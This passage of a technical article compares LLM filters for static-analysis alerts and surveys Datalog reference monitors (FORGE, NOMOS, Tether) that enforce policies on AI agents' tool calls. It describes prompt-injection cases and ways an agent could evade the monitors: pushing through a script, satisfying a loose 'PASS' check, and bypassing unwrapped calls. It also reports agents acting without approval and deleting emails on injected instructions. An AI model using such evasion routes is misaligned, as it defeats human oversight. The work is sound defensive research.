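| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 | 0 of 23 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published rates. The paper describes its recall as the share of real vulnerabilities found, but the figures are consistent with recall measured over the 35 false alerts.

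The share of false alerts removed means little without the last column. Du and colleagues also tested LineVul, an older classifier, which labeled every alert false. It therefore removed all the false alerts, but also every alert for a real bug. Its accuracy was still 76%, because 76% of the alerts were false.

GPT-5 removed none of the real alerts in one study and two thirds of them in another. The prompts in *ZeroFalse* gave the model more guidance, which may explain part of the difference. The data may also contribute, since 29 of the 35 false alerts came from two projects that had no real ones. Both samples are so small that a few alerts change the result a lot. A team can't assume that a model's published error rate applies to its own alerts.

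The type of weakness mattered at least as much as the model. On the OWASP Benchmark, the agent wrongly dismissed about 1% of real SQL injection cases, but 85% of real weak hashing cases and 77% of real weak encryption cases. The agent can trace SQL injection through the code, but whether a hash function is too weak depends on what it protects, and the agent tended to treat these alerts as advice on good practice. Agent policy rules that enforce an organisation's decisions may have the same problem, because the record of the run doesn't show why the decision matters.

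The agent did well on C and C++ projects partly because many of the false alerts were easy to check. At least 12 of the 22 claimed that a variable was unused, which the agent could settle by searching for later uses. It needed to do that search itself, because without an agent's tools the same model recognised only 8 of the 22 as false, and it did no better when the researchers gave it the files that the agent had opened. At Tencent, too, simple prompts removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms.

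Letting an agent search freely can also lead it to wrong judgments. When Xiong and Zhang gave DeepSeek Chat an agent's tools, it misjudged 145 harmless programs that it had judged correctly without the tools. It had started looking for other weaknesses, such as missing cookie settings, and counted those as confirming the original alert.

The models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, at least where the code contains the answer.

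### Filtering the alerts or fixing the rule

A refined query costs almost nothing to run once written, while a filter costs money for every alert it processes. At Tencent, the techniques took between 2 and 110 seconds per alarm and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. Xiong and Zhang's best agent on the OWASP Benchmark cost about $0.15 per alert. At that price, a single pass over the roughly 19,500 results that Sajadi and colleagues collected from ten CodeQL queries would cost about $2,900. That is cheap compared with paying people, who would need 3,250 hours at ten minutes per result, but a team that scans after every change would have to store the verdicts to avoid paying for a full pass each time. A stored verdict, like a dismissal, can remain in place after the code that justified it has changed.

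Filters remove far more alerts than refined queries have so far. Sajadi and colleagues' refinements removed 15.8% of the results and lost 7 of the 56 true ones. Most of the filters in the table removed over 90% of the false alerts, and the share of real alerts they lost ranged from none to two thirds.

Language-model filters are harder to test and correct than refined queries. A refined query gives the same answer every time, so a test program can show whether it still works after a change. Language models can give different answers to the same question. Xiong and Zhang used the models' least random setting, which makes identical answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Du and colleagues asked three times and took the majority verdict. When a refinement hides a real problem, a developer can correct the faulty condition for every project. Fixing the same mistake in a filter means changing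 the prompt, which may also change its verdicts on other alerts.

When alerts share a cause that a rule can describe, such as a `finally` block that releases a lock, it makes sense to fix the query. A filter suits the other alerts, which need to be read one by one.

If Tencent's analyser raised 1,000 alarms, 900 of them false, and LLM4PFA filtered them as it did with Claude Opus 4, people would read 142 alarms instead of 1,000. One round of review would take 24 hours instead of 167, but the filter would remove 12 of the 100 real bugs. Du and colleagues conclude that the filter can replace one of the two rounds of review but not both, because the company expects to keep at least 90% of real bugs. Xiong and Zhang also advise against letting a filter suppress alerts on its own.

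A model can save people time without removing any alarms. At Tencent, a written explanation from the model cut the time to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three, and helped even when it contained mistakes. If the model sorted the alarms instead of deleting them, a mistake would delay the discovery of a real bug but not hide it.

A filter may also read text written by an attacker. Iranmanesh and colleagues' prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the code. The risk is greater when a filter reviews an agent's actions, because the record of a run may contain a web page or email designed to influence any model that reads it. If that filter could lift denials, an attacker who deceived it could get past a rule that had worked correctly.

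### AI findings beside CodeQL's

GitHub also uses AI to add alerts for code that CodeQL doesn't cover. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* announced the public preview in July 2026. The scanner runs when a developer opens or updates a pull request, and its results appear as they arrive, without waiting for other scans. The repository must have CodeQL's default setup switched on, even though CodeQL doesn't do the analysis. In the preview, each run used some of the organisation's AI credits.

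Earlier in the year, Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* reported that GitHub's system had processed more than 170,000 findings in 30 days of internal testing, and that over 80% of developer feedback was positive. If that figure is comparable to Tricorder's click rate, up to a fifth of the reactions were negative, which could be as much as twice the 10% limit above which Google put an analyser on probation. Positive feedback also doesn't show how many findings were real or how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

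A developer who sees a wrong AI finding loses some time, but a filter's mistakes are harder to notice because nobody sees the alerts it removed.

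## Running Datalog rules before an agent acts

A developer can read a CodeQL alert later, but a policy for agents has to allow or block each action while the agent waits, usually without a person involved. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which makes these decisions with Datalog rules. It runs outside the agent and checks every action. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor.

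Researchers have written authorisation rules in Datalog since at least 2002, for systems such as Binder and SecPAL. Those rules mostly depend on who is asking and what they want to access. FORGE's rules can also depend on the history of the run, such as which documents a model read before it proposed an email.

FORGE first circulated in February 2026 under the name PCAS and ran on DDlog, an incremental engine. The current version uses Soufflé. Palumbo and colleagues note that incremental evaluation adds overhead, so re-evaluating the rules for each action is probably faster for short runs.

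### From an intercepted action to a verdict

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. FORGE wraps the functions that pass on these calls in LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and Langroid. It also wraps two Python libraries that send web requests, so a tool can't use them to avoid the monitor. SASY Labs' *Securing AI agents*, a post by FORGE's developers, compares this to aspect-oriented programming, a technique from the late 1990s in which a developer writes a check once and software attaches it wherever it applies. If developers instead copied the check into each function, they could forget to add it to a new one.

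FORGE also records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, with edges to the events it may depend on:

| New event | Events it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Model's response | every message in the history that the model received |
| Message to another agent | the message that the sender passed on |
| Tool result | the tool call and any messages that the tool read |
| User's message | the last message that the user saw |

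The last row is a convention, because an agent's reply doesn't produce the user's next message. With this convention, the taint rules from the vendor example spread taint from the reply to that message. This makes sense if the user is reacting to a summary that an attacker has influenced.

The rules then draw on three kinds of facts:

| Facts about | Example | Where they come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
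| the action | action `a` calls the tool `send_email` | the intercepted call |
| identity | the user has the role `fda-access` | a verified credential or a company directory |
| dependencies | event 6 depends on event 3 | the event graph |

The engine verifies the credential itself, so an agent can't gain a role by claiming it in a message. The verdict comes from one rule, slightly simplified here:

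```
Authorized(a) :- Actions(a), Allow(a), not Deny(a).
```

`Actions` holds the proposed action. FORGE blocks any action that no rule allows, and one `Deny` fact overrides every `Allow`. This settles conflicts between overlapping rules, such as one that allows internal tools and another that restricts email. If an author misspells a tool's name in an `Allow` rule, the agent can't use the tool and somebody will probably complain. The same mistake in a `Deny` rule may go unnoticed, because the action goes ahead whenever another rule allows it.

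When FORGE denies an action, the agent receives a reason and usually a suggestion, which the policy author writes next to the rule. In an example from SASY Labs' *How Enforcement Works*, an agent tries to cancel a flight reservation that it hasn't looked up. FORGE denies the action with an instruction to look up the details first. After the agent does this and tries again, FORGE can use the rules to check whether the customer has insurance.

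Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on MALADE, a group of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. Its agents need approval before they read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 trials without FORGE, they read labels 40 times without approval. With FORGE, the monitor blocked 40 such attempts, and each time the agent obtained approval and continued. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, but the average trial took 67 seconds with it and 59 without. Approval applies only to the agent session that obtained it, so one agent can't rely on another's.

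Facts about calls and dependencies don't capture what a text means, so FORGE's rules can also call outside functions, including a language model. Palumbo and colleagues use this in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people. In their example, a manager asks whether Alex is free this week, and the assistant drafts a reply that mentions Alex's doctor's appointments and stress about a failed client pitch. A rule passes the draft to a language model, which finds that it gives reasons for Alex's absence, and FORGE blocks it. The assistant then rewrites the draft without access to the private records and sends only the times. Such a rule depends on the model's judgment, so a cleverly worded draft could still get through.

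### Workers that wait for the graph

Soufflé normally loads all its facts, computes every result and stops. An agent needs decisions throughout a run, so FORGE keeps a pool of workers running, each with a copy of the event graph in memory. A central service sends each new event, with a sequence number, to every worker. Each request for a decision includes the sequence number by which everything the action may depend on has been recorded, and the worker decides only when its copy has reached that number.

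Suppose an agent reads a web page, which is recorded as event 41, and immediately proposes an email. A worker that had received only the first 40 events would find no taint, and the email would go out. Because the request carries the number 41, the worker waits for event 41 and can then find the taint.

Several workers can make decisions for different agents at the same time, with each decision running on a single thread. Doop's developers recommend a similar approach for analysing many programs.

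Palumbo and colleagues call each worker a "Soufflé-derived Datalog evaluator", which doesn't specify whether it interprets the rules or runs them as compiled code. Documentation for SASY, a tool that the same developers distribute, supports both possibilities. SASY Labs' *Translate a Policy* describes a policy as Soufflé rules and, if needed, C++ functions for tasks such as date arithmetic, which a compiler on the server checks. SASY Labs' *Quick Start* shows how to load a new policy into a running engine, which would be easier with an interpreter. But the version for the coding agent Claude Code has a fixed policy built into the program, according to SASY Labs' *Enforce Policy on Claude Code*. The choice probably matters little for speed, because Soufflé's interpreter usually takes about twice as long as compiled code on program analyses, and FORGE's decisions take less than a millisecond.

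### No push without a passing scan

Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding agent that can edit files and run shell commands. The command `git push` publishes changes to a shared repository, where other people may start using them. Before a push, the policy requires a scan for leaked passwords and keys and a static analysis for security holes. Changes to the list of packages that a project uses need another scan. With shorter names, the rules for the static analysis are:

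```
Passed(s)    :- CurrentDepends(s), ScanResult(s, text),
                contains(text, "PASS").
Covered(e)   :- RecentEdit(e), Passed(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- RecentEdit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- IsPush(a), Uncovered(e).
```

`CurrentDepends(s)` means that the proposed push depends on event `s`. A scan covers an edit if the scan passed and depends on the edit, which means the edit came first. Datalog can't directly express "every edit has a passing scan", so the rules deny the push if they find an edit that no scan covers.

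In the paper's example, a user asks for a search feature in a small web service. The agent puts the visitor's text directly into a database command, creating a SQL injection vulnerability. The unit tests pass because none of them covers injection, but when the agent tries to push, it is denied. It then runs the scan, which finds the vulnerability. The agent rewrites the command, and the next scan passes. If the first edit is event 2, the failed scan event 3, the second edit event 4 and the passing scan event 5, the rules derive the following. The last row adds a case in which the agent makes another edit before it pushes.

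| Push attempt | Edits | Passing scans | Covered edits | Uncovered edits | Denied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| after the first edit | 2 | none | none | 2 | yes |
| after the passing scan | 2, 4 | 5 | 2, 4 | none | no |
| after another edit, event 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 2, 4 | 6 | yes |

The agent therefore can't run a scan early and add dangerous code afterwards. SASY's version for Claude Code has a similar rule for leaked secrets. SASY Labs' *Claude Code has your shell. What's watching it?* points out that the agent can't get past this rule by printing "no leaks found", because SASY runs the scanner itself.

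The printed rule looks for the letters "PASS" anywhere in the output, so a failed report that quotes a variable called `DB_PASSWORD` would satisfy the check. The rule also ignores the scan's arguments, so if the tool lets the agent choose a folder, a clean scan of an empty folder would count.

In a taint rule, surplus edges can only add denials, but in the push rules, an extra edge from a scan to an edit can mark the edit as covered and lift a denial. Suppose one agent edits its copy of the code and tells a second agent, which then scans its own unedited copy. The event graph shows that the scan depends on the edit, but the scan never examined the edited code. Program analysts distinguish facts that may hold from facts that must hold, and rules that require proof of a scan or an approval need the second kind. The MALADE policy avoids some of the problem by accepting only approvals within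 the same agent's session.

The policy also depends on the accuracy of its scanners. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the policy misses any vulnerability the scanner misses. A false alarm keeps the push blocked until the agent changes harmless code or a person intervenes.

Another rule blocks further edits once uncovered edits total more than 1,000 changed lines, so that the agent scans before problems accumulate. As printed, the rule could stop the agent from fixing a vulnerability that the scan finds, because the edits remain uncovered after a failed scan. The rule could avoid this by counting failed scans too, and a push would still require a passing scan.

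### Small runs and quick decisions

To measure speed, Palumbo and colleagues ran up to 32 agents at once on eight airline tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. With 32 agents, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, including the wait for the event graph. The median measured from the agent's code was 0.72 milliseconds, because that time also includes interception and sending the request.

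They then recorded 998 requests from 128 sessions and replayed them to the monitor 100 times in a row. The monitor made about 24,000 decisions a second. The replay used a finished graph that the workers had already loaded, so no worker had to wait for new events. It also left out the model, the tools and the code that intercepts actions. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a service with live agents would reach.

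The sessions were also short, averaging about eight requests each. Longer runs are harder because each model response depends on everything in its history, so the event graph becomes dense. If half the events in a single agent's run are model responses, a run of 200 events has about 10,000 edges and a run of 2,000 has about a million. The larger graph is comparable in size to the OpenJDK library, on which Soufflé's simplest points-to analysis took 35 seconds, too long to wait before each action.

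The number of decisions grows as well. Suppose the agent proposes an action in each response, and the engine applies the recursive taint rule from the beginning every time. In the worst case, where every event is tainted, the engine follows every existing edge at each decision. The 200-event run then needs about 340,000 matches in total, and the 2,000-event run about 334 million. An incremental engine would follow each edge only once, so the longer run would need about a million. Palumbo and colleagues expect incremental evaluation to help with long runs, and name FlowLog as an engine that could make this approach worthwhile.

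The monitor hardly affected the total time of complete customer service conversations. Airline trials averaged 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without, and retail trials averaged 63.6 seconds with it and 63.8 without. Running the language models takes nearly all of that time.

### Customer service rules

τ²-Bench has 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Palumbo and colleagues ran each task four times with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All agents had the company's rules in their prompt, and half of the trials also ran under FORGE with a Datalog version of those rules.

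The airline policy allows a cancellation only under certain conditions, such as a recent booking, a business class ticket, or insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Under the retail policy, the agent has to authenticate the customer before it looks at products. Each policy contains several dozen rules, far fewer than the 600 in Doop's core.

| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, FORGE | Retail, prompt only | Retail, FORGE |
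| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that succeeded | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Chance that all four trials succeed | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Success on tasks where FORGE denied something | 38.6% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Success on tasks where it denied nothing | 84.8% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The last two rows count each combination of task and model separately. They show that the gain came from tasks where FORGE intervened, as expected if the denials caused it. The February version of the paper reported a much larger improvement on this benchmark, from 48% to 93%. The current version covers all 164 tasks.

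The results also vary between models. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Gemini's drop came entirely from tasks where FORGE had blocked nothing, so it was probably chance. The overall gain in retail was 1.1 percentage points, smaller than Gemini's 1.5-point drop, so it could be chance too.

FORGE denied 246 tool calls in 199 of the 1,968 trials it monitored. The most common reason, accounting for 85 calls, was that the agent had not checked some information or obtained the customer's consent. Another 42 calls were attempts to cancel airline reservations that did not qualify for cancellation. After a denial, the agent still completed the task in 76.5% of the airline trials and 82.4% of the retail trials.

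The success rates miss some violations that a monitor can prevent, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked at product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. The rates also don't show how many denials were wrong. A false denial lowers the success rate only if the agent can't find another way to finish the task.

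### The cost of surplus edges

Palumbo and colleagues used a different benchmark, AgentDojo, to measure how well FORGE stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a document, email or web page. The agent does office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and in the attacked runs its tools return text containing such instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in five rounds, each with 97 harmless runs and 949 attacked ones.

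They compared two policies. The flow policy, which they took from a research system called FIDES, blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, and blocks sending confidential data to anyone who isn't cleared for it. The finer-grained provenance policy checks whether the user or another trusted source supplied the recipient or target of an action. In all the results below, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with AgentDojo.

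| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further defence | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Language model chooses the allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

For one Slack task, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the harmful calls, even when FORGE blocks all of them. Without those cases, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the flow policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining successes all came from a travel task in which the attacker wants the agent to recommend a certain hotel. The agent can do this with one sentence in its final answer, which FORGE did not check in these tests.

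Both policies thus stopped nearly every attack, but the flow policy also stopped most legitimate work. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a letter from a landlord and email a summary to Anna, whose address is in the request. The letter is untrusted, and the model's next response depends on everything it has read, so the email is tainted. The flow policy blocks it even if the letter contains no hidden instructions.

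A context-insensitive points-to analysis makes the same kind of error when it mixes up the objects from a method's different callers. An analyst can separate the callers by tracking more contexts, which takes more computation, but more computation wouldn't prove which text led to which of a language model's responses.

The provenance policy gets around this by checking the value instead of asking what influenced the model. For recipients, the main rules are roughly:

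```
Deny(a)     :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), Recipient(a, v), not Anchored(v).
Anchored(v) :- UserRequest(q), contains(q, v).
Anchored(v) :- KnownRecipient(v).
```

The email to Anna goes through because her address is in the user's request. If the letter causes the model to try to send the summary elsewhere, FORGE blocks the email. The email to Anna is still tainted, and the letter may influence what it says, so the policy allows some risk so that the agent can complete more tasks. The policy also blocks some legitimate requests. If the user asks for a reply to the landlord and the address appears only in the letter, the rule denies the email unless the operator has listed the address.

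Other rules concern the type of action and its target. An agent may delete something only if the user asked for a deletion and either named the target or described how to find it. If the request is to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the listing that the tool returned and compares it with the agent's choice. But if the agent deletes that file and reads the listing again, the next file becomes the largest, and this check would allow the agent to delete it too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that denies the deletion if any listing in the run points to a different file. The provenance policy has to include details about particular requests and tools, much like refined CodeQL queries have to include details about particular projects.

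The flow policy refused at least one action in 287 (59%) of the 485 harmless runs, and the provenance policy did so in 151 (31%). Most of these refusals were probably false denials, because nobody was attacking the agent, although an agent can also attempt an unauthorised action by mistake. By comparison, Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop code from compiling.

Of the runs with a denial, the agent completed only 10 of 287 under the flow policy and 36 of 151 under the provenance policy. In τ²-Bench, agents recovered from about four in five denials. The two results come from different models, but the reasons for the denials also differ. An agent can look up a reservation it forgot to check, but it can't remove a document from its history, so it may have no way to recover from a flow denial.

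The 33.2% applies to the flow policy in FORGE, not to FIDES as a whole. FIDES combines its policy with a planner that can hide tool results from the model, which may keep untrusted text out of the context.

### When the guarantee holds

Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE's decisions match the policy, provided that the monitor intercepts every action and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee holds even if the language model is confused or hostile. However, it covers only the policy as written, which may not express what its author wanted.

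FORGE checks only actions that go through the functions it wraps, so code that opens a network connection directly, for example, bypasses it. According to SASY Labs, SASY's Python client doesn't check web requests by default, and if it can't use an agent framework, it skips the framework with only a warning. An operator who misses the warning could run agents with unchecked tool calls. A setting makes the client require the framework instead.

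The facts can be incomplete if a function starts several tasks at once and no wrapper records the messages they send. FORGE could then decide before those messages reach the event graph. Information may also move through shared files or memory, with no message connecting the writer to the reader. In OpenClaw, all conversations shared one memory, so private health details could appear in a reply to a manager. Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant into four agents with separate memories, which can exchange information only through a tool that FORGE monitors.

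Even FORGE's own Datalog policies have gaps. The companies' rules in τ²-Bench allow the agent only one tool call at a time, but the policies omit this rule, and about a third of the airline turns with tool calls contained more than one call. The airline policy also accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation without tying it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to one booking could count for another. FORGE can therefore enforce its policies perfectly and still allow actions that the airline would forbid.

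The developers also note that someone has to write the policy before the run, so FORGE can't adapt it to an unusual request, and that plain Datalog has no built-in way to represent time or uncertainty. A policy author who wants to limit an agent to ten emails an hour has to handle the timestamps by hand. An uncertain classification, such as a 60% chance that a text is confidential, has to become a yes or no before the rules can use it.

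### Checking the design before deployment

A team can also run Datalog rules over the design of an agent system before any agent runs. The facts then record which agents can delegate to which others, which tools each can call, and which data stores the tools can reach. The blog post *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* gives rules for finding paths that avoid every check:

```
Unchecked(x, y) :- Edge(x, y), not Verified(y).
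Unchecked(x, z) :- Edge(x, y), not Verified(y), Unchecked(y, z).
```

`Verified` marks parts of the system that enforce a check. Suppose users can write to a support agent, which can delegate to an accounts agent. The accounts agent can delegate to an operations agent with access to the customer database. If the accounts agent verifies each request, the rules derive no unchecked path from the user to the database. If a developer later lets the support agent delegate directly to the operations agent, the rules derive `Unchecked(user, database)`, even if no agent has taken that route.

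The post's larger example has five agents, each of which can delegate to two others and use three or four tools. By its count, there are 15 possible chains of delegation up to four steps long, which lead to between 45 and 120 paths to data stores. The engine doesn't need to list every path, because it can use a table of which part of the system can reach which. The system has about 20 parts, so the table has at most about 400 rows. The check takes hardly any time, so a team can repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or an agent.

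Like ordinary program analysis, this covers everything the system could do, but it can't show whether an agent will take a path it finds. An agent might never use the path in normal work and still follow it after a prompt injection, so the post recommends testing the agents' behaviour as well. FORGE, by contrast, finds a dangerous path only when an agent tries to use it.

Checking the design could also predict false denials. If the same agent reads web pages and sends email, a flow policy will block its emails in every run where it reads a page first. A team that finds this early can give the two jobs to separate agents that share only safe data, as in the vendor example, without loosening the policy.

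## Maintaining a large rule set over agent runs

FORGE's airline and retail policies contain several dozen rules each. Two similar systems have used smaller sets: NOMOS has enforced up to 16 rules, and Tether's main policy has 24. An organisation whose agents use hundreds of tools would need far more, and people would have to keep those rules correct as the tools and the organisation's policies change. Program analysts have practices for each stage of writing and maintaining a rule, from naming the facts it uses to repairing it years later, and agent systems have adopted some of these practices.

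### How often a rule may be wrong

Suppose a policy has 200 rules, a harmless run contains 50 tool calls, and the engine checks every rule on every call. These numbers are only illustrative. The run then involves 10,000 checks. If each check wrongly denies a call once in 10,000 times, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false denial is:

```
1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^10,000 = 0.63
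```

So an error rate that sounds excellent for a single rule would disrupt 63% of harmless runs. Other error rates give these results:

| Each check is wrong once in | Harmless runs with a false denial |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | nearly all |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 195,000 | 5% |

A real policy would disrupt somewhat fewer harmless runs, because most rules apply to only a few tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for agents. Its airline policy has 10 rules for 14 tools, but only 16 of the 140 combinations of rule and tool are active. If only a tenth of the 10,000 checks could go wrong, an error rate of one in 10,000 would disrupt 9.5% of harmless runs, and keeping that to 5% would require a rate of at most about one in 19,500. Errors also cluster, because a rule that wrongly blocks one kind of request usually does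 so every time. The false denials then fall on fewer runs, but the users who make that request never get it done.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a monitor that checks coding agents' shell commands blocks harmless runs. The monitor's 24 rules blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. A policy with 200 rules that erred as often as these, independently of one another, would block about a third of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues also point out that attacks are rare, so most blocks will hit harmless work. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and the monitor stopped it, the monitor would also block about 46 harmless runs, so only about 2% of the blocked runs would be attacks.

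A false denial does more harm than a false alert, because it stops the task while a user waits, and often nobody is there to overrule it. A denial message that suggests a next step reduces this harm. In FORGE's customer service trials, agents still completed the task after about four in five denials. At that rate, 13% of harmless runs would fail in the example, instead of 63%. But the rate may be lower for false denials, because many of FORGE's denials concerned steps that the agent had skipped and could still take, while an agent that is falsely denied may already have done what the message asks.

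Even a clear message doesn't always help. In one of NOMOS's airline runs, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The monitor blocked the second attempt because NOMOS allows only one attempt per confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it told them it couldn't complete the booking and transferred them to a person.

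### Naming the facts

Agent policies need a layer like CodeQL's library classes, which shield queries from changes to the raw tables, because each host (the program that runs the agent) gives its tools different names and arguments. Palumbo and colleagues wrote FORGE's push rules for the particular tools of VS Code Copilot Chat. They note that moving the policy to another host would mean listing that host's tools for editing and pushing, while the logic about scans and edits would stay the same. A table can hold the part that changes:

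```
IsEdit(e) :- Call(e, host, tool), EditTool(host, tool).

EditTool("host A", "write_file").
EditTool("host B", "apply_patch").
```

A wrong name in a denial rule produces no error. A NOMOS policy for an agent that handles email, files and calendars had several such names. One rule was meant to deny sending anything to a recipient the user hadn't named. It read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool calls it `recipients`, so the rule never denied an email. The same kind of mismatch disabled five of the six active combinations of rule and tool. With the policy, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of attacked runs, compared with 7.3% without any rules.

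The developers then added a check that compares the arguments a rule reads with those the tool accepts. If they don't match, the compiler switches to a broader condition that the tool can supply. The developers applied this repair to the old rules and replayed the recorded runs. In all 41 runs where such an attack had succeeded, the repaired rules blocked a call that the attacker wanted.

Tool names are little help in checking an agent if one tool can run any shell command. FORGE recognises a push by looking for "git push" in the command, so an agent could probably get past the rule by putting the push in a script and running that. Tether avoids this problem by observing what each command does. It runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 abstract actions such as `copy` and `uploadNet`. It makes the changes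 permanent only if the policy allows every action. A rule about uploads therefore applies whether a command-line tool or a Python script does the uploading.

This translation does the same job as a CodeQL extractor, and any mistake in it affects every rule. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated file operations whose correct translation they knew in advance. They also had an agent try to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as the developers fixed the gaps it had found, such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

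### Sharing definitions

CodeQL's queries share one definition of how taint spreads. Agent systems also share definitions, but mostly within one product. NOMOS has 34 hand-written conditions for its three customer service domains, and the language model that drafts the rules may use only those conditions. Tether applies the same 24 rules to every task in two benchmarks, changing only the file labels and the lists of permitted hosts and paths. One Tether policy can also require another. Sistla and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that no added rule can override a required policy, so a security team could write the required policies and let other teams add rules.

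An error in a shared definition causes problems wherever a rule uses it. One of NOMOS's conditions asks whether the user requested an action, but for most tools it only checks that the user asked for some kind of change. Yu and colleagues ran their rules on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, and this definition let through unwanted actions in three of its four areas:

- In a travel task, the agent added an event from an attacker's text to the calendar. The user had only asked it to send an email.
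- In eight runs of office tasks, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B deleted a total of 37 emails on an attacker's instructions.
- In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent responded to an injected request by paying someone the user had paid before. The condition counts any payment to a known recipient as requested.

A more exact definition could close all three gaps, but the developers have not released the code for the conditions, so nobody outside the company can correct it or build on it. None of the papers on FORGE, NOMOS and Tether describes a rule library that separate projects import and update, as CodeQL users do with packs.

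### Translating a policy document

Most organisations already have their rules in English, so both FORGE and NOMOS can use a language model to translate them. FORGE's translator first splits the document into numbered requirements. Each Datalog rule has to name the requirement it implements, so a program can list the requirements without a rule and the rules without a requirement. Palumbo and colleagues call this coverage.

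The pipeline also checks that each rule is faithful to its requirement. A language model that sees only the Datalog describes the rule in English, and the pipeline compares that description with the original text. Finally, the pipeline records the agent working without enforcement, has a language model judge each proposed action against the English document, and revises the rules until their verdicts agree with the model's.

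Palumbo and colleagues produced five airline policies this way, using recordings of ten tasks, and tested each policy 15 times on three other tasks. Two of them succeeded in all 15 trials, like the hand-written policy. The others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the policy blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The main mistake was roughly this:

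```
// The faulty translation
Deny(a) :- IsCancel(a, r), !CoveredReason(r).

// What the airline's document means
Eligible(r) :- BusinessClass(r).
Eligible(r) :- BookedWithin24Hours(r).
Eligible(r) :- CancelledByAirline(r).
Eligible(r) :- Insured(r), CoveredReason(r).
Deny(a) :- IsCancel(a, r), !Eligible(r).
```

The customer's reason matters only when insurance is the basis for cancelling, but the faulty rule requires a covered reason for every cancellation. All the checks passed because the recordings contained only three cancellation attempts, and all three broke the policy. A rule that denied every cancellation would also have matched the judge's verdicts. A test set with one permitted cancellation of each kind would have exposed the error.

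NOMOS checks whether a drafted rule can work at all. Its developers had a small open model draft rules from the airline and retail documents five times and then applied a few simple checks, which need only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables. The checks found these defects:

| Defect | Airline, 79 drafts | Retail, 53 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
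| The rule demands confirmation before harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The four retail drafts in the first row came from a sentence telling the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. As drafted, the rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have called any tool. Most of the other drafts were duplicates, and the final policies had 10 and 5 rules. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake.

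NOMOS checks each rule separately, so it misses deadlocks between rules. If one rule blocks tool A until tool B has run, and another blocks B until A has run, both pass. Recursive rules could find such loops at any length, at least where only one tool can satisfy each condition:

```
Needs(t, u) :- Guards(rule, t), OnlyClearedBy(rule, u).
Needs(t, v) :- Needs(t, u), Needs(u, v).
Stuck(t)    :- Needs(t, t).
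```

Enforcing the compiled rules reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on τ²-Bench's airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on its retail tasks. Yu and colleagues identified violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. Agents completed more of the airline tasks (47.6% instead of 39.2%) and about as many of the retail ones. The airline agent made a third as many changes as it did without the rules, because the monitor refused many of the calls it attempted.

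### What a proof can cover

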